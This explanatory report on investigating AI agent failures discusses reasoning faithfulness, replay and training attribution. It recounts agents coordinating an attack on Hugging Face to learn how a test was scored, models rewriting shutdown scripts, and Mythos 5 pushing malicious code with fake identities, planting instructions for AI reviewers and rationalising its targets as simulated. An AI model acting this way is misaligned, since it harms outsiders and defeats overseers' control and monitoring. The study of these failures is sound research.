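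Despite these gaps, the investigators reconstructed the sequence of events in detail. Late on 8 July, an agent began leaving messages in the names of folders on the package server. After deciding that its exercise was impossible, it asked other agents for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet. Early the next morning, it found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers, and by the afternoon another agent was running commands there. In all, about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

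The records also point to one condition that led to this. In OpenAI's evaluations, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym exercises had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board, which is strong evidence that unsolvable exercises drove agents there. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they could work. These effects are hard to separate completely, because an agent with a solvable exercise may finish before it finds the board.

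The agents' motives are harder to establish, and two investigations reached different conclusions about them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline that Hugging Face published after its first announcement. The company had reconstructed about 17,600 actions, mostly from logs it recovered from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. It concluded that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. The inference was reasonable, because the only customer content they had accessed was five datasets that appeared to be related to such tests.

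Wijk and colleagues could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and they concluded that most agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. Their AI analysts examined 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. Of these, 97 expressed interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. The analysts judged that scoring was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives often overlapped. Hugging Face had therefore identified a real motive, though probably not the most common one.

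The agents' reasoning also revealed a mistake that would have been almost impossible to infer from their actions. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a shortcut to the answers. They kept looking for ways to deceive the scoring program because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed the program would check how they had obtained each answer. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI was running no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. If so, a false belief about the test helped to cause the attack on Hugging Face.

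Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent tried to.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that some outside process shut them down, but do not know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, so it is unclear how much further the attack would have gone if the agents that stopped on 12 July had kept running.

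### Does written reasoning reveal the real reason?

These findings about motive rely on the agents' *chains of thought*, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. A model can write a plausible explanation that leaves out what actually influenced it. Researchers test for this by planting a hint. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, and suppose it answers C. They then ask again with an added note saying that an expert favours A. If the model now answers A, the note probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether its reasoning acknowledges this. The result is

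r = (changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint) / (all answers the hint changed).

In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint changed a model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both are now old models. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The acknowledgement rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by kind of hint, and the lowest was 35.5%. The figures also depend on who or what decides whether a passage counts as an acknowledgement. In related work, Young classified the same 10,276 changed answers by three methods and got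 overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

For an investigator, this affects how much to conclude when a model's reasoning does not mention a suspected influence. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that a stray note did or did not cause a wrong answer, and that the model never credits a note that had no effect. If the reasoning does not mention the note, the probability that it was the cause becomes

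(1 − r) / (2 − r).

With Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate of 25%, the absence of a mention lowers the probability that the note was responsible only from her initial 50% to 43%. With the best rate in Young's test, the probability falls to 9%, so the absence of a mention would be useful evidence that the note was not responsible.

Young's keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a company that stores only what the user saw will lose most of this evidence.

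Stated reasons can also mislead. When a model in these experiments changes its answer because of a hint and does not say so, it usually gives another reason, which may sound convincing. So an agent's claim that it wanted to understand the scoring program does not prove that this was its motive. In the Hugging Face case, however, the agents' behaviour supports the claim. Some risked failing their own exercises to collect information about the scoring program for other agents, which would make little sense if they only wanted solutions for themselves.

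Baker and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model's reasoning can be very useful for detecting misconduct even if it does not reveal everything that influenced the model. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, for example, an agent's reasoning showed that it planned to cheat by skipping tests of its code. A model can answer a multiple-choice question without mentioning a hint it was given, but an agent that works for days on a complicated task probably needs to write down much of what it intends to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote openly about cheating. Although many wanted to deceive the scoring program, Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that any tried to do so by disguising their reasoning.

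OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how explicit the agents were. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for, and a monitor may do less well on misconduct nobody has seen before.

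Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative. According to Young, Chen and colleagues found that models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues found that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, and Wijk and colleagues suggest that this may be why the agents did not disguise theirs. An investigator therefore needs to know how the developer trained a model before relying on its reasoning, and usually only the developer has that record.

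## Can running the system again settle the question?

An investigator who reads a trace, even a complete one, can only suspect which step mattered. If someone saved the state of the system, she can test her suspicion by repeating part of the failed run with one thing changed. Researchers call this *counterfactual replay*, and it is the closest she can get to an experiment on a single failure. Some researchers also use it to study a model's motives.

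### How a replay works

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, tested AI judges on failed runs from a simulated online retailer. In one run, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. It read the policy, looked up the orders and issued the refunds, then emailed the customer at step 43 and finished at step 44. An automatic check failed the run because the email was incomplete. A replay that tests step 43 goes like this:

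1. A program restores the retailer's records to their state just before step 43. It repeats the agent's first 42 actions and checks that each gives the same result as before.
2. The program sends a corrected email in place of the agent's own.
3. The same agent carries on alone until it finishes.
4. The program does all this five times, then five more times with the original email, and compares the results.

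With a corrected email, the agent passed the check in five runs out of five. With the original email it passed once, perhaps because it noticed the omission and wrote again. Canale and Soulis measure the effect of a change as

effect = (share of successes with the change) − (share of successes without it),

which here is 100% − 20%, or 80 percentage points.

The unchanged runs are necessary because agents often recover by luck. When Canale and Soulis restarted 62 failed runs at a random step without changing anything, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time, even though the researchers had already left out failures that looked unstable. They cite another collection of failures in which unguided reruns repaired only 6.90%, so there is no standard rate of lucky recovery to subtract.

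It also helps to hold the first 42 steps fixed. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) points out that rerunning a whole task is expensive, and that the result is hard to interpret because later steps may differ for reasons unrelated to the change.

### What replay has achieved so far

Ma and colleagues, who doubted many of Who&When's labels, built DoVer to test suspected mistakes by experiment. Agents often make several attempts at a task in one run, each with a new plan. For each attempt, a language model names a likely mistake and writes a correction, either a new plan or a better instruction from the lead agent. DoVer loads the state saved at the step of the suspected mistake, inserts the correction and runs the system from there three times.

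| Tasks | Attempts corrected | Reruns that succeeded | Suspicion confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web tasks) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA (general questions), from Who&When | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (mathematics), different agent software | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

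DoVer counted a suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeeded, and as refuted if the agents mostly followed the correction but still got hardly any further. It confirmed or refuted roughly 30% to 60% of its suspicions this way, depending on the tasks. In one refuted case, the suspicion was that the browsing agent had failed to find a data file, so DoVer told the agent to open it. The agent had already opened that file, and the reruns failed again.

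In most of the inconclusive cases, the agents could not carry out the correction. DoVer instructed one agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for scrolling that far. Ma and colleagues added the tool and improved how PDF files were handled, and DoVer could then solve three cases that had been inconclusive. Rewording the instructions would not have fixed those failures, so even an inconclusive replay could reveal something worth repairing.

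DoVer's success rates may overstate how well it works. Ma and colleagues describe no control in which they restarted the agents without a correction, so some of the successes may have been luck. The model that wrote the corrections also had the right answer to the task, and could have steered the agents towards it without repairing the suspected mistake. But a second attempt alone is not always enough, since the researchers had a model criticise the final answer and try again in 26 of the failed GAIA runs, and none succeeded.

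In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, an AI judge chose up to three suspect steps and predicted what each should have produced. It then altered the input to steer the agent away from the mistake and watched the next three steps. The replay stopped there because many failures came from the design of the system, and even a good correction might not have made the run succeed. Replay raised the judge's accuracy at finding the failing step from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about six more correct answers out of 220. Its accuracy at naming the component responsible barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.7%.

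TraceElephant labels the step at which failure became inevitable, but this test checks for something else. Three better steps after a correction don't show that the run was certain to fail without it. Replay could hardly show that anyway, because even if ten reruns from some point all fail, the chance of success from there could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence).

### Why a repair may not reveal the cause

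A successful replay shows that a change is enough to rescue the run, at least some of the time, but not that the original step was faulty. Suppose the refund agents begin by greeting the customer. If an investigator replaced the greeting with an instruction to refuse the refund, the shop would keep its money, even though the greeting was harmless.

Several different repairs may also work. Canale and Soulis imagine an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy would rescue the run, and so would correcting the amount. Their compensation case has the same pattern:

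| Change to the run | Successes with the change | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Step 34: look up one more order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Step 43: send a corrected email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

An engineer can choose between the repairs at steps 34 and 43, both of which worked, by asking which would prevent more future failures. The reruns are less useful to someone who has to say where the failure began, because the results are consistent with a bad email, a missed order that led to a bad email, or both.

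Replay applies the but-for test to a working system, so it too would miss both out-of-date sources in the refund case if an investigator corrected them one at a time. Canale and Soulis tested 13 AI models on the 62 failures and found five that none of the models could repair with a single action. They suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

Rerunning from an early step can also make that step look like the cause when it isn't, because the agent redoes the later steps too. Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a refund, and the agent obeys such instructions half the time, at step 4. If the investigator reruns from step 1 with a new greeting, half the runs succeed and the greeting seems to matter, when in fact the rerun only gave the agent another chance at step 4. *Causal Agent Replay* deals with this by choosing the latest step at which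 redoing a decision still rescues the run. Here that is step 4, since reruns from step 5 would all fail. Rerunning from step 1 with the old greeting would also rule out the greeting, since half of those runs would succeed too. But the latest-step rule shares TraceElephant's bias towards the last component able to stop a mistake.

### Why the same input can give different answers

Developers can often stop a model from choosing tokens at random by setting its temperature to 0, which makes it always take the most probable token. Even then, the answers vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. This produced 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens.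 Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store a model's numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, a computer gets 0.1 for 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) but 0 for (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰, because the 0.1 is rounded away when it is added to the much larger number. Inside a language model the differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so the answers diverge from there.

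Thinking Machines found that the order varies because a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how it groups the additions. Many engineers had assumed that the order varied because the processor's parallel parts finish at unpredictable times. Batch size depends on traffic, so one customer's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service, and nobody is likely to record that number alongside her conversation.

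Thinking Machines rewrote the affected calculations so that the order of addition stays the same for any batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. But the fix slowed the system down. A test with a smaller model took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds after an improvement. An investigator can easily tolerate that delay, but a company that serves millions of people would need far more hardware. An investigator also can't count on recovering the original answer by turning the fix on after a failure, because the system would then give the same answer every time, and it might not be the one that caused the trouble.

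A repeated request may also be routed to a different server, and Thinking Machines' remedy does not guarantee the same result on different hardware or software versions. Anthropic's routing bug in 2025 was an extreme case of this routing problem. Customers usually cannot choose the server or find out which one answered. By contrast, *Causal Agent Replay* reports that a model repeats its answers exactly when it runs on a local machine, handles one request at a time and uses a fixed starting point for its random numbers.

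### Restoring the rest of the system

An agent's environment can be random too. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) used a test environment whose tools fail at random. They replaced the language model with a fixed program, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. They saved the environment in 24 states and restored each one several times. The restored runs from each state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

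The saved copies held all the data but not the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, every run matched the original. Before then, the restored runs were all wrong in the same way, so an investigator who compared them only with each other would have trusted them. The final grades were the same in every run, so they would not have revealed the error.

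Whether a replay counts as faithful depends on what the investigator compares. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, repeated the recorded actions of 71 failed runs in a set of simulated apps. With the original settings, as far as they could reconstruct them, 42 runs matched on printed output, database changes and final verdict. When they reset the random numbers before every action, 68 matched. Most of the gap came from harmless differences in text about when a login expires, though a live agent might have reacted to those. In four runs, the output and verdict matched but the data did not. Such a replay is good enough to check whether the task failed, but perhaps not to test a repair that uses the data.

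### How many reruns are enough?

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 reruns, because 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.37. An engineer needs about 3,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Both figures assume that conditions stay the same. If the failure happens only when servers are busy, rerunning the system on idle servers will not reproduce it.

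Comparing two versions of a system can take many runs as well. If one version fails at a rate p₁ and the other at p₂, the number of runs needed for each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Engineers need about 585 runs per version to tell a 5% failure rate from a 2% rate, and about 6,700 to tell 5% from 4%. If each task takes an agent an hour, even the easier comparison takes 1,170 hours of run time across the two versions, though engineers can do many runs at once.

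Large effects need far fewer runs. If a failure occurs almost every time and a correction almost always prevents it, five runs of each kind are fairly convincing. They are not enough to make a smaller difference convincing. In the compensation case, three of the five runs with the extra lookup at step 34 succeeded, and none of the five without it did. If the lookup made no difference and three of the ten runs were going to succeed anyway, the chance of all three falling in the same group of five would still be one in six.

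DoVer's two-out-of-three rule has the same problem. If an unchanged rerun succeeded 27.7% of the time, as in Canale and Soulis's retailer, the rule would confirm 19% of suspicions by luck alone. With a 6.9% success rate, it would confirm about 1%. DoVer's tasks were different, so neither figure applies directly, but they show how much the missing control could matter.

### One failure or a higher failure rate

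Even enough reruns to measure a failure rate may not show what caused a particular failure. Suppose the shop tries its refund agents on 1,000 requests with the old instructions, and they make 20 wrong payments. With new instructions, the same requests lead to 50. The new instructions clearly raise the failure rate, but they may not have caused a given wrong payment.

If each request has a definite outcome under each set of instructions, at most 20 of the 50 would have gone wrong anyway. The new instructions therefore caused at least 30 of the failures, or 60%, but the totals don't show which ones. Repeating each request under both sets of instructions would identify them if the agents always gave the same answer to the same request and instructions. If the agents choose partly at random, each request has some chance of going wrong. Rerunning it many times gives a better estimate of that chance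 but doesn't show why it went wrong that one time.

The cause of a single failure may also be useless for preventing others. One of those eight Feynman answers probably tipped towards "New York City" because of a rounding difference that would change nothing in most other conversations. An engineer can ignore that difference and work on the failure rate. Someone harmed by a single answer has more reason to want that answer explained, but there may be no explanation that a rerun could recover.

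### What nobody can restore, and when replay works

Some parts of a run are gone by the time anyone investigates. DoVer saves an agent's browsing history but cannot restore a website that has since changed. A developer may retire the model, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, or update it without changing its name. An employee who approved a refund in a hurry cannot repeat that decision as she first made it, because she now knows how it turned out. An agent may have spent weeks adding to its stored notes and overwriting old ones, so the notes it used on the day are lost unless someone kept copies.

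Replay can also be dangerous if it repeats real actions, such as letting an agent delete PocketOS's live database again to see whether a clearer instruction would have stopped it. For this reason, *Causal Agent Replay* excludes real tools and uses imitations, which are useful only to the extent that they behave like the real ones.

These obstacles are a reason to prepare for replay before failures occur. Ma and colleagues could not replay the published Who&When failures because the logs contained only the agents' messages, so they had to run the tasks again and collect new failures with saved states. Adding replay to a second agent system took about 1,000 lines of code and a few days of one engineer's time, which is a small effort for a company that expects to investigate failures regularly.

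Replay works best when the failure recurs reliably and an engineer has a complete saved state, a fixed copy of the model, tools that are safe to run again and an automatic check of the result. Canale and Soulis's retailer met most of these conditions, although some of its agents ran on hosted models that can change. The single corrections chosen by the best AI judge, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51.3 points on average.

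Even there, many failures were unsuitable for replay. Of the agents' 124 clear failures, only 78 recurred in at least one of two fresh attempts, and just 62 of those recurred reliably enough to use. A stronger agent then produced only three repeatable failures in 210 attempts. When the researchers restarted those three without changing anything, the agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the reruns. If other strong agents behave like this, replay will suit a shrinking share of failures, because a correction can add little when the agent would probably have succeeded on a second try.

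## Can a failure be traced to a model's training or motives?

When the evidence points to the model as the component that failed, an investigator still can't say why it behaved as it did. A model's behaviour comes from the text it learned from, the rewards its developer used to train it further, and the instructions it is following at the time. People chose all of these, and they can change one without changing the others.

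On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. OpenAI reduced the problem within days by rewriting the model's standing instructions, then withdrew the update. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, attributes much of the problem to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some of OpenAI's testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company released it because the measurements looked good. The model was at fault, but the new reward, users' liking for agreement and the decision to release the update also contributed.

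### Tracing an answer to training data

*Training-data attribution* tries to find the training examples that made a model produce a particular output. The ideal method would remove an example, train the model again and see what changed. Since nobody can afford to do this for billions of documents, researchers estimate the result with an *influence function*, which Koh and Liang brought to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). If z is one of n training examples and q is the output to be explained, removing z changes the model's loss on q by about

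ΔL(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The *loss* L is low when the model gives a text a high probability. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how a small change in each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would affect the loss on the training example z. ∇L(q) does the same for the output q. The Hessian, H, describes how the gradients of the average training loss change as the parameters change, and its inverse, H⁻¹, is used to estimate where the parameters would settle if one example were removed. A positive result means that the output would have been less probable without z.

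A model with one parameter shows how the estimate can be wrong. A shop predicts delivery times by averaging four past orders of 2, 2, 2 and 6 days, which gives 3 days. The same calculation, applied to the prediction instead of the loss, estimates that leaving out the 6-day order would lower the prediction to 2.25 days, but the other three orders average 2. The estimate is off because the formula describes the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight, and removing one order out of four is a large change.

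For a large model, the main difficulty is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, H would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, so researchers use a simplified version. They also need to compute a gradient for each training document they want to consider. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers rarely train large models for that long.

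Researchers check such estimates by retraining the model. Removing one document usually has an effect too small to distinguish from the randomness of training, so they remove many random groups, retrain after each removal, and compare the changes with the predictions. A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the effects perfectly. Koh and Liang removed single examples from a small image classifier's training data and got 0.86. The results got worse as models grew. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found the estimates fairly good for shallow networks and often wrong for deep ones. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reported consistently poor performance on several tasks.

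*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) has since produced better results. It calculates the effect of each example through the whole course of training instead of assuming that training has settled. When its developers removed a small share of the data and retrained, its predictions correlated with the actual results at above 0.9, including for a language model with 2 billion parameters. But it requires a training run that can be repeated exactly, and explaining one output takes several times as much computation as the training itself. The test also covered fine-tuning, a short additional round of training on a small dataset, so a frontier developer would need far more computation.

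Overdetermination is a problem even for an exact method of measuring influence. If two hundred web pages repeat a false claim, each gets an influence near zero. A text can also have high influence without containing the claim. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues traced facts through 160 billion tokens of training text in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024). Their influence method was better than ordinary keyword search at finding passages that affected the model's answer, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact. Someone suing over a false statement might want the passages that state it, while an engineer trying to remove it would want the passages that affect the answer.

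Attribution can still suggest where a strange behaviour came from. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied an approximate form of attribution to models with up to 52 billion parameters. For the largest model, the passages identified as influential in an assistant's objection to being shut down included science fiction about AIs that behave like people. This fits the idea that the model was imitating a familiar character, but the researchers searched only text from the first stage of training, so they can't rule out a contribution from later stages.

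Deliberately changing the training data gives firmer evidence. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the assistant supplied the flawed code, which a search for suspicious documents could easily have missed. Still, showing what such data can do to a model does not establish what caused one bad answer from a model trained on everything else as well.

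### Motive or misunderstanding?

An investigator without access to training can still test what the model was responding to by changing its instructions or the facts it has. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some of OpenAI's models rewrote the shutdown script so that they could continue, even when told to allow the shutdown. Many people took this as a sign that the models had a drive for self-preservation.

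Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the experiment that July in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They noticed that the instructions conflicted, because the model was told to finish the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would stop it from finishing them. Its written reasoning mostly described the shutdown as an obstacle to the task. When they added that allowing the shutdown took priority over the problems, every model they tested, including OpenAI's o3, stopped resisting.

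Palisade's researchers replied with more tests. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (September 2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish reported that some newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly instructed not to interfere. In one condition the rate reached 97%. Clearer wording usually lowered the rate, but the models interfered more often when the instruction was in the system prompt, even though developers normally put rules there.

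Rajamanoharan and Nanda's result is good evidence that the conflict was a but-for cause in the runs they studied. One sentence about priorities would probably not have removed an overriding wish to survive. But the conflict was not the only cause, since models from other companies had complied under Palisade's original wording. Developers should care about that difference too, because people often give unclear instructions and still need to be able to stop the machine.

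### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In a more serious case in July 2026, agents attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to find protected data in simulated computer networks. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that targeted outside people or organisations or otherwise went beyond the limits of the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

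In the worst run, Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods and failed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Mythos 5 then concluded that the target system got software from GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and looked for a related project. It chose one belonging to a developer with no connection to the test. It got around GitHub's sign-up checks, proposed a change containing malicious code, and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. It also left hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read its messages.

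A member of the public distrusted the code and opened it in an isolated environment. When a reviewer raised problems, Mythos 5 called them an "honest mistake", appeared to correct them, and tried to add the malicious code again. The maintainer never approved the change, and AISI found no resulting harm. On 28 July the institute's security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. They stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

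XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic examined eight more runs and found that in six of them Mythos 5 had repeatedly tried to guess the password of the computer running the evaluation. In five, it had expected an AI to review its code and tried to influence the reviewer. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these.

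AISI lists several conditions that contributed. The table sets them beside the evidence, including some from the later experiments.

| Condition | Evidence that it mattered | Why it does not explain everything |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that were faulty or nearly impossible | Some instructions put the network needed for the solution off limits; Mythos 5 attacked it anyway in 7 of 10 such runs | Agents also exceeded their limits in some runs with correct instructions |
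| Open internet access | No agent could have reached GitHub without it | Five of the seven models had it and stayed within limits |
| Developers' cyber safeguards switched off | These filters exist to block dangerous operations | They might have blocked the actions without changing what the agent was trying to do |
| No rule against using the internet this way or deceiving people | A later experiment with an explicit prohibition stopped most attacks | It did not stop all of them |
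| Mythos 5's own tendencies | It exceeded its limits in 9 of 43 runs, against 1 of 79 for the other models | Some agents shared accounts, so the runs were not fully independent |

Most of these conditions probably pass the but-for test for the attack on the maintainer. AISI chose the internet access and the missing safeguards, and Anthropic trained the model, so each could truthfully point to something the other had done. AISI did accept that it had not reconsidered internet access quickly enough as models improved.

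AISI could not say at first how far Mythos 5 had understood that its targets were real. This case is harder than the shutdown case. An agent that mistakes a stranger for a character in an exercise needs better information, but that won't fix an agent that knows the stranger is real and attacks anyway.

### What the follow-up studies changed

On 23 October 2026, AISI (2026) published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and Anthropic released a separate analysis of the same runs. In the institute's full study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two explanations by replay.

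Long-running agents periodically compress their history into a summary to avoid rereading everything. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, including that the agent was on the live public internet, that the maintainer was outside the permitted targets, that nothing in the exercise used his software, and that the attack would affect real people. The agent continued from there for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access generated the replies to its commands, so the replay could not harm anyone. The researchers ran each version 25 times and separately asked the model for its assessment of the target.

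After about four of the clarifications, most of Mythos 5's answers described an attack as harmful and out of scope, but with all 16 it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. This result would have been unlikely if the true rate were below 86%. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues emphasise that even this section did not always work, which is alarming in a system that can act on the internet. But the fall from 25 runs to 3 is just as informative, because it suggests that Mythos 5 could hold back when the record included an instruction to do so, and that information about the harm was not enough. Besides forbidding the attack, the section repeated that the people were real and included an instruction to undo the agent's earlier actions. Testing a version with only the prohibition would show which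 part mattered.

Other models showed a similar gap between answers and actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

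The original summary was itself misleading. It called the maintainer and another developer "personas" and used the word "sim" as if parts of the real world belonged to the exercise, much as the first agent in the returns budget turned seven months of orders into "last year". The researchers replaced this language with neutral wording in every version of the experiment. Mythos 5 still attacked, so the misleading words were not needed to keep the attack going, though they may have helped start it.

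### Bad reasons that all point the same way

Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 of its arguments that they considered plainly invalid. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 treated a project file with instructions for Claude as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, but many human programmers use AI assistants and keep such files. In 17%, it argued that the target must be part of the exercise because a proper exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider. That follows only if the exercise had authorised the attack.

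Mythos 5 used more of these arguments than weaker models from the same company, so a lack of ability is an unlikely explanation. It also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated as the attack went on. An AI judge reviewed what the agent had seen in 25 of these runs and found evidence against a link with the exercise in 18, no evidence in six and evidence for a link in one. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", meaning the model tended to reach conclusions that let it continue its task.

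The pattern is suggestive, but some of it comes from the method. The maintainer really was a person, so poor arguments that he wasn't are easier to spot than poor arguments that he was. The researchers say they saw no clearly invalid arguments that he was real. They also used Opus 5, one of the models under test, to classify the answers and run the simulation. The rise during the attack is better evidence, because the same model was given the same question with little new reason to answer differently.

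Anthropic had studied related incidents in September. The testers caused the initial confusion by telling Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, when a mistake had connected it to the open internet. But according to Järviniemi and colleagues, Anthropic found that Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating its targets as simulated, and thought that its monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in one incident because the model's explanation made it look harmless.

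### When the model suspects a test

The institute built 100 simulated security exercises to learn whether the incident was a fluke. In each, the agent started with a summary of its failed attempts and could try to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model reached the final stage, an attempt to deliver malicious code.

| Model | Attempted to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
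|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model's attack rate can be low only because something prevented it from attacking. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but its reasoning suggests that it mostly stopped because it hit obstacles. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for more text in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher.

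Anthropic's newer Claude models behaved far better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have contributed, but Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models have better values or are better at recognising when their values are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs. The newer models raised it much more often, and generally stayed within limits when they did.

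A hypothetical example gives some idea of how much test awareness could matter. If a model says in 270 of 300 runs that it may be in a test, and its only attack comes in one of the other 30, its attack rate in those 30 is about 3%. That is ten times the overall rate but still far below Mythos 5's 60%. Awareness could hide a rate that high only if the model recognised the test in nearly every run. It might recognise the test without writing that down, however, and then nobody can do this calculation.

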